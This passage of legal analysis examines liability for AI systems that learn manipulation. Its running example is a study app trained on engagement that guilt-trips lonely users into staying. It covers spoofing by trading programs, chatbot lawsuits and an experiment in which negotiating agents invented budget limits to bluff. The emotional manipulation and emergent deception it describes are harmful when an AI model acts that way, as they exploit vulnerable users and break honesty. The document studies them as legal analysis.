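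For the study app, the balance of benefits favours the FTC, because Firm B could remove the sad goodbyes and still offer the same help with algebra. It is harder to decide whether users could have avoided the injury, since they can close the app but may not understand why that is so difficult. The FTC would have the most trouble showing substantial injury, because it has said that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily be enough. It would want evidence that the app affected users' health, money or schoolwork.

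Common-law fraud, by contrast, generally requires that the speaker make a false statement knowingly or recklessly, intending someone to rely on it. In the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that the company had the right to use steam power, believing that official consent was a formality. The authorities refused consent and the company failed. The House of Lords held that the directors were not liable for deceit because they had honestly believed what they said, even if they had been careless.

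Before month 3, nobody at Firm B knew that the app was making false statements, so a fraud claim would probably fail. The FTC could still order Firm B to stop. Getting refunds for users is harder. One route requires the FTC to show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Firm B's knowledge after the ticket could therefore affect what it has to pay, even though it does not affect whether the practice was unlawful.

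In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the company behind Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### Manipulation of financial markets

Financial law has dealt with manipulative software for longer, and Europe and the United States have chosen different rules. Suppose a trading program learns by trial and error which strategies are profitable. It has 100 contracts to sell, and it has learned that it gets a better price by first placing a very large order to buy. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The program sells them the 100 contracts and cancels its buy order before anyone can accept it.

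A trading program could learn to place false orders that mislead other traders, a practice known as spoofing. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. An authority could therefore act against the program's owner without proving that anyone had planned the false orders. The owner would have a defence if they showed that they had a legitimate reason for the orders and had complied with an accepted market practice. Criminal liability is narrower, because the EU requires member states to criminalise market manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

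In the United States, spoofing is the offence of bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade. Michael Coscia, the first trader a jury convicted of it, had commissioned software to place such orders in futures markets. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act like a decoy. If the program had learned the same strategy on its own, prosecutors would have had no such witness. Other American rules are less demanding, and some cover recklessness, but an owner who neither knew of the strategy nor consciously ignored the risk would have a good defence.

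An effect-based rule is easier to apply to markets than to conversations. An order that the program almost always cancels is a misleading signal, and the exchange records every order and cancellation. Regulators can often compare prices just before and just after the misleading order. Firm B's records are nearly as detailed, but they show only what users wrote and how long they stayed, not whether the app impaired their judgement.

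### State laws on companion chatbots

US states have started to pass laws specifically on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

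These laws mostly regulate disclosure and emergencies. Neither would directly prohibit the study app from saying it will be hurt. An earlier version of California's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other means of increasing engagement, but legislators removed that provision. A regular reminder that the app is a computer would contradict its claim to have feelings, but users might still feel guilty, since those in the De Freitas experiments responded to pleading from chatbots they knew were chatbots.

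Washington State went further in 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027. Companies that know a user is a minor, or that direct their chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures to prevent manipulative engagement techniques. These include simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation. This describes the study app's behaviour almost exactly, and the rule applies whether a designer wrote the reply or training produced it. The provision does not protect adults, and because it requires "reasonable measures", liability again depends on whether the company took enough care.

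Firm B might say it sells a study aid, not a companion. California excludes chatbots that companies use only for certain practical purposes, such as customer service or productivity. But its definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether the system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. An app that responds to loneliness by telling users it is attached to them may have become a companion through training, even if Firm B never marketed it as one.

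### Whether effect-based rules catch honest persuasion

Critics of effect-based rules could object that all successful persuasion changes behaviour. If Firm B's app truthfully tells a student that her exam is in three days and she has not practised fractions, she may stay for another hour. A rule against influencing how long people stay would prohibit this reminder as well as the guilt trip.

None of these laws has such a rule. The reminder gives the student accurate information that bears on her decision, so it does not mislead her or impair her ability to choose. The AI Act would also require significant harm, and the FTC would ask whether she could have closed the app and whether the extra practice was worth it. The European Commission accepts that persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, and that advertising is not manipulative in itself. Its guidelines allow subliminal techniques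 in a language-learning app if users know about them and freely agree.

The Court of Justice applied these limits in *Compass Banca* (2024). Italy's competition authority had objected to a lender that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, because it thought this could make people believe they needed the insurance to get the loan. The Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's judgement, but held that offering the products together was not automatically unfair and that the authority had to consider the circumstances.

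The thresholds make the rules less predictable. A company can check whether a statement is false, but it cannot know in advance how much pressure a court will consider appreciable. This is a stronger objection than the fear that the law will prohibit honest reminders. Blacklists help with familiar tricks, and Washington's description of making users feel guilty about ending a conversation is specific enough for an engineer to test, but neither will cover new tactics that emerge from later training.

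The thresholds also exclude some manipulation. If the study app made each of its 2,000 lonely users stay an extra ten minutes a day, with no other consequences, the AI Act would probably not apply because the harm would not be significant. Consumer law might still apply, since a false statement that changes a consumer's decision can be enough. The different thresholds make sense because the AI Act reserves its much larger fines for serious harm.

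## Defective design and negligence

A user who became ill after months of sleepless nights with the study app would normally sue in tort for compensation, since a fine against Firm B would not provide any. Two kinds of tort claim do not require proof that anyone meant harm. In a product liability claim, the court asks whether the product was defective, and in a negligence claim, whether the company took reasonable care. American claimants usually bring both.

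Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI mostly fits existing tort law, which needs only targeted changes. This is largely right for learned manipulation, because neither defective design nor negligence requires that the designer intended the defect, just as a carmaker can be liable for fuel tanks that catch fire by accident. It is harder to show what counts as the "design" of a trained system, what design would have been safer, and how the system affected a particular person.

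### Two tests for defective design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Few people expect a study app to tell them it will be hurt if they leave. The claimant could use saved conversations as proof and would not have to explain how the app learned the behaviour.

This test is weak here because people may have no settled expectations about chatbots. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. A court might decide that the emotional effects of a language model are too unfamiliar for jurors to judge that way. Florida's Supreme Court has been more willing to use the test for complex products.

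Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. In many states the claimant must also identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. California's rule is more favorable to claimants, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The sad goodbye does not appear in any design document or line of code at Firm B, so the claimant would have to treat the reward, the training data and the safeguards as the design. An expert could retrain the same base model without rewarding minutes of use, give both versions the same conversations, and compare the replies. If the retrained version taught algebra equally well and rarely pleaded with users, the claimant would have strong evidence of a safer alternative. Proposing only a filter would be less convincing, because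 Williams and colleagues found that filtering sometimes made manipulation subtler.

Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which normally means that an item departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. This would help claimants, because a company is liable for manufacturing defects however careful it was, and the claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. The classification suits a model trained by mistake on corrupted data. It suits the study app less well, because the training worked as Firm B had set it up, every user received the same model, and the fault was in what Firm B chose to reward.

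### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about a risk that the company knew of or could have discovered. It should be enough for the claimant to show that training for engagement was known to produce manipulative replies to some users. The claimant would not have to show that Firm B could predict the sad goodbyes.

The claimant must also show that a warning would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when the danger is emotional pressure. Firm B could have told users that the app was trained to keep them online and might pretend to have feelings. A parent who read this might have deleted the app from a child's phone, but a lonely adult might have read it and still felt guilty. The design claim is therefore stronger than the warning claim for most of the app's users. A warning also does not generally excuse a company that could have made the product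 safer at reasonable cost.

### The elements of negligence

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Duty depends largely on whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, so a company cannot escape it just because it did not expect the exact words its AI system produced.

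Breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour:

a company is negligent if B < P × L

B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution would prevent only part of the expected harm, its burden is compared with that part. Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, but it explains why they expect more care when the burden of a precaution is small or the possible injury is grave.

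The relevant precautions for a system that learns are choices about rewards, tests, monitoring and the ability to restore an earlier version. *Operational Agency* proposes that courts examine a system's safety architecture as evidence of whether its makers met the standard of care. This is sensible as long as courts also check whether the safeguards worked, because a company could install extensive filters that didn't cover conversations with vulnerable users.

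The last element excludes many of the app's users. American courts readily compensate physical injury, but they restrict negligence claims for emotional distress alone, and the rules differ between states. Someone whose only harm was losing an hour a day to the app would probably recover nothing.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American ruling on chatbots concerns Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy who started using Character.AI at 14 and died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, she alleged defective design and failure to warn, each under both product liability and negligence.

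In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed nearly all the claims to proceed. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. According to Garcia, many characters insisted they were real people, and some presented themselves as licensed therapists. The characters also imitated human hesitation with sounds such as "Uhm". The app did not verify users' ages, and until August 2024 app stores rated it suitable for 12-year-olds.

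The company argued that its app was a service, not a product. Courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products. In 1991, for example, the Ninth Circuit rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. Conway distinguished the app from the ideas expressed in it and held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects, such as the missing age checks and the programmed human mannerisms.

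This distinction is hard to apply to learned manipulation, which harms people through words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But every chatbot reply is possible only because of the chatbot's design, so that reasoning could turn any complaint about words into one about design. A claimant against Firm B would do better to challenge the decision to reward minutes of use without testing the result, because a court can assess that decision without judging the ideas in any message.

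On negligence, Conway rejected the argument that the company had a special relationship with the boy, since it had no custody of him. She found instead that the defendants had a duty because, by releasing the app, they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was directed at the boy when his mother was not present.

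Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting. Garcia alleged that Google knew from internal research about dangers in the model underlying the app, and that it supplied computing services tailored to the company's needs. Firm A did considerably less than Google allegedly did if it only sold Firm B a general-purpose model and did not know about the tuning.

Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested her allegations. The ruling does not bind other courts. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this may give claimants false hope, though he also thinks such lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry.

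### Raine v. OpenAI and later cases

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about suicide methods. Their claims included defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence.

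The plaintiffs later added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm. If they prove this, they will have a stronger claim to punitive damages, but the case will be less useful as a guide to liability for behaviour that no one chose. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Raine had misused the product and broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. There is no known verdict.

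More families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three further lawsuits in October 2026 accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### The trials against Meta and YouTube

Social media cases have gone further. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) notes that the verdict came a day after another in New Mexico.

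The jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies appealed in July.

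Jury selection began in late October in a second trial brought by individuals, against Meta and Snap. The trial concerns features such as endless scrolling, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) describes the claim as deliberate addictive design.

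State governments have obtained much more money. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and add protections for children, ending a federal trial and settling the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Of those states, 29 had brought the claims on trial (Novak Jones, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*, 2026). The settlement set no precedent on whether the platforms were unlawful.

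The K.G.M. verdict shows that a jury can hold a company liable for carelessly building a product that is hard to stop using. But engineers at Meta and YouTube chose to build features such as autoplay and knew what those features did, while Firm B chose only to reward its system for minutes of use. Firm B's lawyers would argue that the company was therefore less careless. A claimant would reply that choosing that reward without checking the result was itself a design choice.

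### Free speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's whole lawsuit because users have a right to receive what its chatbots say. American courts have protected video games and films on similar grounds. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

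She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when its algorithm simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like, or when the company hands a decision to an AI tool. On this reasoning, the less anyone at Firm B chose the app's words, the weaker its free speech claim becomes, so arguing that nobody intended the sad goodbyes would undermine one of its own defences.

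On its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE criticises the ruling for its "cursory" treatment of the issue. The criticism has merit, because a listener's interest in receiving information does not obviously depend on whether a person composed it. A student who asks a chatbot about an election has that interest even if nobody at the company chose the answer.

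But a court could accept that chatbot output is often speech and still allow many design claims. Requiring an age check, a limit on session length or a change in the training reward does not depend on disagreeing with a particular idea. A rule against telling users that the app will be hurt is more open to a free-speech challenge, because it concerns the content of a message. Firm B's best reply would be that the app is playing a character, but that is harder to argue for a product sold to teach algebra.

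### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim must normally sue the user. Lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly raised this protection during K.G.M.'s trial. Her lawyers focused on design features, which the companies had created themselves.

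The Ninth Circuit had accepted a similar distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Two boys and a friend died in a car crash after one of them used a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. Their parents alleged that the feature encouraged dangerous driving. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the claim concerned its duty as the designer of a product and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

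The distinction is less clear for recommender systems. If a system learns to show a depressed teenager one distressing video after another, the company has trained the system, but other people made the videos. Meta and YouTube can argue on appeal that endless scrolling would not harm anyone without such content.

A chatbot's maker has a weaker case for protection under Section 230, because its own system generates the replies. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case. Firm B might argue that its app was trained on other people's text, but no other person provided the sentence that kept a lonely user online.

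### Causation and the user's own choices

A claimant must show that the defect or carelessness probably caused the injury. This is harder for one user to show than for an authority with thousands of records. Suppose that 10% of lonely users would become depressed with an ordinary study app, and 15% with Firm B's. Among 2,000 lonely users of Firm B's app, 300 become depressed instead of 200. The app has caused about 100 extra cases, but the chance that it caused any one user's depression, based on these figures, is only one in three, and a civil claimant normally needs to show a chance of more than one half.

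The claimant would need individual evidence, such as messages showing that she stayed up because of the app's pleas, or medical records showing a decline after the tuned version arrived. Herbosch compares the problem to medical malpractice, where a patient might have died even with proper treatment. Some American states compensate such patients for the lost chance of recovery. That approach would compensate all 300 users for a third of their loss, but courts have mostly confined it to medicine.

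In suicide cases, defendants also argue that the person's own act broke the chain of causation. Courts traditionally accepted this argument unless the defendant had custody of the person or owed them some other special duty. The argument is weaker if suicide is the risk that made the product dangerous. Conway allowed Garcia's claims to continue, which left a jury free to find that the app had caused her son's death. The parties settled, so no jury decided the point.

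Firm B could also argue that its users were free to close the app. In most states a claimant's own carelessness reduces the award, so a user who was 30% at fault for a $100,000 loss would receive $70,000. In some states, including Florida, a claimant in a negligence case who was more than half at fault recovers nothing. Courts expect less care from children than from adults.

This defence should carry less weight when the product worked by impairing the choice that the company blames for the harm. A lonely person who stays on the app out of guilt has made a choice, but the app's false claim helped produce it. It is also hard to call it misuse when someone tells a conversational app that they are lonely, because any company that sells such an app should expect this.

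### When the company cannot pay

Winning a case may not bring compensation. Suppose the maker of a companion app goes bankrupt after many users sue it, and a buyer pays $30 million for the business.

That sum would cover only five claimants at the $6 million the jury set for K.G.M., even if no one else were owed anything. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the proceedings normally come first, and injured users share what is left with other unsecured creditors. A buyer can often take over the business free of most old claims. Insurance may help if the policy covers this kind of harm.

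A small company can tune a model for very little money and reach many people with it, so it may easily cause more harm than it can pay for. This gives claimants a strong reason to also sue larger suppliers, as Garcia did with Google. Lawmakers could instead require companion app companies to carry insurance, as drivers must, which would also give insurers a reason to check how the apps are trained.

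### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the old rules, although a substantial modification after that date can bring them under the new ones. The directive imposes strict liability, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

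The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. Judge Conway had to decide by analogy whether such software was a product, but the directive settles the question for the EU. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product, and the needs of the people it is meant for.

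According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Firm B could not defend itself just by showing that nobody had expected the sad goodbyes. It would probably count as a manufacturer, because it sells the app under its own name. Firm A could be liable as a component maker, but only if the base model was itself defective. Firm A would have a defence if the defect came from how Firm B designed the app.

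The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. A user could claim for diagnosed depression, but not for feeling guilty for a few evenings. It also does not cover lost time or most purely financial losses.

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. The presumptions would help a user who has copies of her own conversations but cannot inspect the training records, though she may still find it hard to show that a defect or causal link is likely, as in the example of the 300 depressed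 users.

A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may exclude this defence in some cases. The standard is objective, so it includes knowledge that the company never looked for. The relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which for an online app can be its whole life. Since researchers had already published ways of finding this kind of manipulation, Firm B would have little chance of succeeding with this defence for an app released in late 2026.

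The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely on national rules, which differ in how much claimants must prove.

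### The study app before and after the support ticket

Before month 3, a negligence claim against Firm B would depend on whether it should have tested for a problem that nobody had reported. Suppose a sensible estimate at launch put the chance that the tuning would teach the app to manipulate vulnerable users at 10%, and the resulting harm at $1 million. The expected harm would be $100,000. A $20,000 test with an 80% chance of catching the problem would prevent $80,000 of that, so a reasonable company would run it. If the chance of manipulation were only 1%, the test would prevent just $8,000 of expected harm, and skipping it would be reasonable.

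Published research and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o make the higher figure easier to defend, so Firm B was probably negligent before anyone complained. The claimant would still have to show that the test would have revealed the sad goodbyes. A test comparing replies to lonely and contented users would probably have revealed them. A general safety test might have missed them, and if so, the failure to run it did not cause the harm.

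The ticket in month 3 makes breach much easier to prove. If it raised the estimated chance of a real problem to 50%, and half the harm was still to come, the same $20,000 test would prevent $200,000 of expected harm. Firm B could also have restored an earlier version of the app while it investigated, so waiting three months would be very hard to justify.

The date matters for each claimant too. If a careful company would have needed two weeks to check the complaint and fix the app, the delay caused only the harm that came after those two weeks. A user who became ill in month 2 must prove that Firm B should have tested earlier, while one who joined in month 4 can rely on both the failure to test and the delay.

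A company's knowledge of the manipulation could also increase the damages it owes. In California, a jury may add punitive damages if a company consciously disregarded people's safety, but a director, officer or senior manager must have done so, approved it or known of it. If only a support worker read the ticket reporting the manipulation, the company's delay in acting on it may be negligent without justifying punitive damages.

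## Attributing a system's conduct and intent to a company

A company acts and learns things only through people or machines, so a court that finds Firm B liable has to attribute something to it. Attribution means treating the conduct or state of mind of one actor or machine as that of another person or a company. The court has to decide conduct and state of mind separately. It could easily decide that the study app's sad goodbyes were Firm B's own messages and still find that nobody at Firm B meant to mislead anyone. Most consumer law requires only the first finding, but fraud also requires a guilty state of mind.

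### Employers and employees

An employer is generally liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. If a courier speeds to finish his round and hits a cyclist, the courier company must pay, even though it had told him to obey the speed limit. The usual justification is that the company profits from the work, controls it and can insure against the risk.

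EU competition law is just as strict. In *Musique Diffusion française* (1983), the Court of Justice held that the European Commission can fine a company for the actions of anyone authorised to act for it, even if its managers did not know about them. *Liability for Anti-Competitive Conduct of a Third Party under EU Competition Law* (Knapp, 2018) gives the example of an employee who exchanges confidential information with a competitor. The employer is liable even if the employee disobeyed senior management, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors*.

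The UK regulator CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed it. Firm B could not avoid responsibility to British users by pointing out that Firm A had supplied the model.

That guidance concerns consumer law, which mostly does not require intent. The comparison is harder to apply to price-fixing. Nicole Kar, a competition lawyer at Paul, Weiss, noted in *Financier Worldwide* in August 2026 that employers' liability has limits, and that it is not yet clear whether a business would be liable if its AI agent fixed prices in a way the business could not have foreseen.

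An employer is normally liable for a wrong that an employee has already committed, including whatever state of mind the wrong requires. When two sales managers agree to fix prices, the law treats their agreement as their employers' agreement. Two programs that have separately learned to punish discounts may not have agreed on anything. Treating the programs like employees attributes their prices to the companies, but it does not establish an agreement.

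### Outside contractors

A company has more protection when an independent contractor breaks the law. The leading EU case, *VM Remonts* (2016), concerned a Latvian public tender. One bidder had hired a law firm to help with its bid, and the law firm passed the work to a consultancy. The consultancy coordinated that bid with two competitors' bids. Latvia's competition authority fined all three bidders.

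The Court of Justice held that a company is liable for an independent contractor's part in a concerted practice if any of these conditions is met:

- The contractor was really working under the company's direction or control.
- The company knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the contractor, and intended to contribute to them.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen their anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

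The bidder that had hired the law firm did not have to pay a fine, because a Latvian court had annulled the fine and that decision became final. But the third condition covers companies that never wanted or knew of any collusion. Knapp objects that the court that set this condition did not explain what a company should foresee, and that few companies have the staff to monitor all their contractors.

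This objection is stronger for a subcontractor the company has never met than for pricing software. A hotel can ask a software supplier whose data it uses before signing a contract. The CMA warns businesses that they may break the law if they can reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told them that it does.

Whether software resembles an employee or a contractor depends largely on who runs it. In *Voestalpine* (2015), an EU court treated a sales agent as part of the company he represented, because he bore no economic risk and could not set his own business strategy. A program that a hotel runs for itself also has no independent business, so it is closer to an employee. A supplier that runs a pricing service for many hotels is an independent business, and the conditions in *VM Remonts* would apply to it.

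In both situations the authority must still prove a concerted practice. People coordinated the bids in *VM Remonts*. If two hotels' systems learn to coordinate by themselves, foreseeability may justify attributing each system's conduct to its hotel, but it does not establish the contact between competitors that EU law requires.

### Software suppliers as agents

Attribution can also make a supplier liable for a decision that its customer appears to have made. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

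*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that American employment discrimination law covers an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to its software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims that the software disadvantaged protected groups, which do not require intent. Attributing the screening to Workday did not make it intentional. These rulings were preliminary, so Mobley still has to prove that the software discriminated.

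An agent normally works under someone else's control, so it is odd to call Workday the agent of customers who cannot see how its software ranks applicants. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can override a rejection, audit the results, switch off a feature or end the contract. This argument is convincing for a large employer with those options, but less so for a small business that buys a sealed product on standard terms.

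Chang would not extend liability to every supplier. A company that ranks candidates takes part in the hiring decision, while one that supplies a database for storing their applications does not. The supplier of a general-purpose language model falls somewhere between the two, depending on what it does with the model for each customer.

### California's AB 316

Some companies may try to avoid attribution by blaming the machine. Air Canada did this after its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

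Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no example of this defence succeeding, so the law is mostly a precaution.

AB 316 leaves other defences in place, so a defendant can still present evidence that its AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault. Legislators added this clarification after business groups warned the Senate committee that courts might exclude such evidence. The law does not create strict liability, and claimants must still prove every element of their case.

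Foreseeability is likely to cause the most argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quotes an earlier analysis, according to which the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The final text does not go that far. Firm B may not argue that the app decided by itself to plead with users, but it is still allowed to argue that no reasonable company would have expected training on ratings and minutes of use to produce such pleading. That argument is weak, since researchers had already described the risk.

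### *Quoine v B2C2* and the programmer's knowledge

When a rule requires knowledge or intent, a court also has to decide whose mind to examine. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of market prices, and most orders disappeared. The exchange then automatically bought ether for customers whose loans it was closing. The remaining offers included B2C2's, at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether.

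Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. But no one at B2C2 was watching when the programs made the trades.

The majority examined the programmer's state of mind because the program was deterministic, meaning it always did exactly what he had written. They asked what he knew or should have known from the time he wrote it until the trades took place, and whether he had meant to exploit a mistake. He had chosen the extreme price as a safeguard for times when the program lacked market data, and had not planned to profit from mistaken buyers, so B2C2 won.

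One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

Suppose that B2C2 had instead used a program that learned in training that asking for ten bitcoin per ether is profitable when other sellers disappear. The programmer chose profit as the goal but never saw the price, so a court that examined only the programmer's mind would find nothing to hold against B2C2. A company would then face less legal risk the less its staff knew about its software. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

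### Four answers for systems that learn

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) proposes varying the intent requirement with the system's autonomy and transparency. If a person uses AI to help make a decision and can understand its advice, courts can apply the usual tests of intent. If the system acts alone and nobody can explain its choices, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its owner placed on it and how closely the owner monitored it. In the altered version of *Quoine*, a court would ask why B2C2 had set no maximum price and no alarm for a trade at 250 times the market rate.

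Those questions are sensible, but they mostly concern carelessness. If a court treats carelessness as intent, a company that monitored its software badly could face penalties meant for deliberate wrongdoing.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) avoid this problem by not looking for the machine's intent. They worry that companies could use AI to escape liability that depends on intent. They would therefore apply objective standards, which either presume an intention from someone's conduct or require reasonable behaviour regardless of intent. In copyright cases, for example, they would ask whether an AI company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of arguing over each output.

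This approach focuses on the people who design and use AI, and it suits claims for compensation. It is harder to apply where lawmakers required intent, as in fraud, so that people would not be liable for honest mistakes. The legislature, rather than a court, would have to replace that requirement with a standard of reasonable care.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) uses a concept of functional intent, which treats a system as intending an outcome because its behaviour is organised to bring that outcome about. The paper points out that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed a contract to sell his farm had to honour it, although he said he was joking, because the buyer reasonably took him seriously.

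The researchers also ran two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a web server while they made files and settings fail. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its method but never replaced its goal. In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms, although their instructions did not mention bluffing.

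The second experiment is more relevant to manipulation because the invented budgets show that deception can emerge as a method. The agent's persistence in the first experiment shows little about this, since a person had set the goal it pursued. Gervais and Nay argue that a company that gives an agent broad discretion should bear the risk of how the agent uses it, much as a company is generally bound by false statements its human agents make within their authority.

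They stop short of attributing guilt to a machine in criminal law. Prosecutors should instead ask whether the people who released the system knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. Without this limit, a company could be guilty of a deliberate crime because of a strategy that careful testing had failed to find.

A fourth group would attribute intent only to people and compensate victims through strict liability. The law professor David Vladeck argued for this in *Machines without Principals* (2014), which mainly discusses driverless cars. In his view, if a car crashes and nobody can explain why, its makers should pay, because the victim is blameless, the makers can spread the cost, and a long search for someone at fault would waste money. He also thought predictable liability would be better for innovation than an uncertain search for fault.

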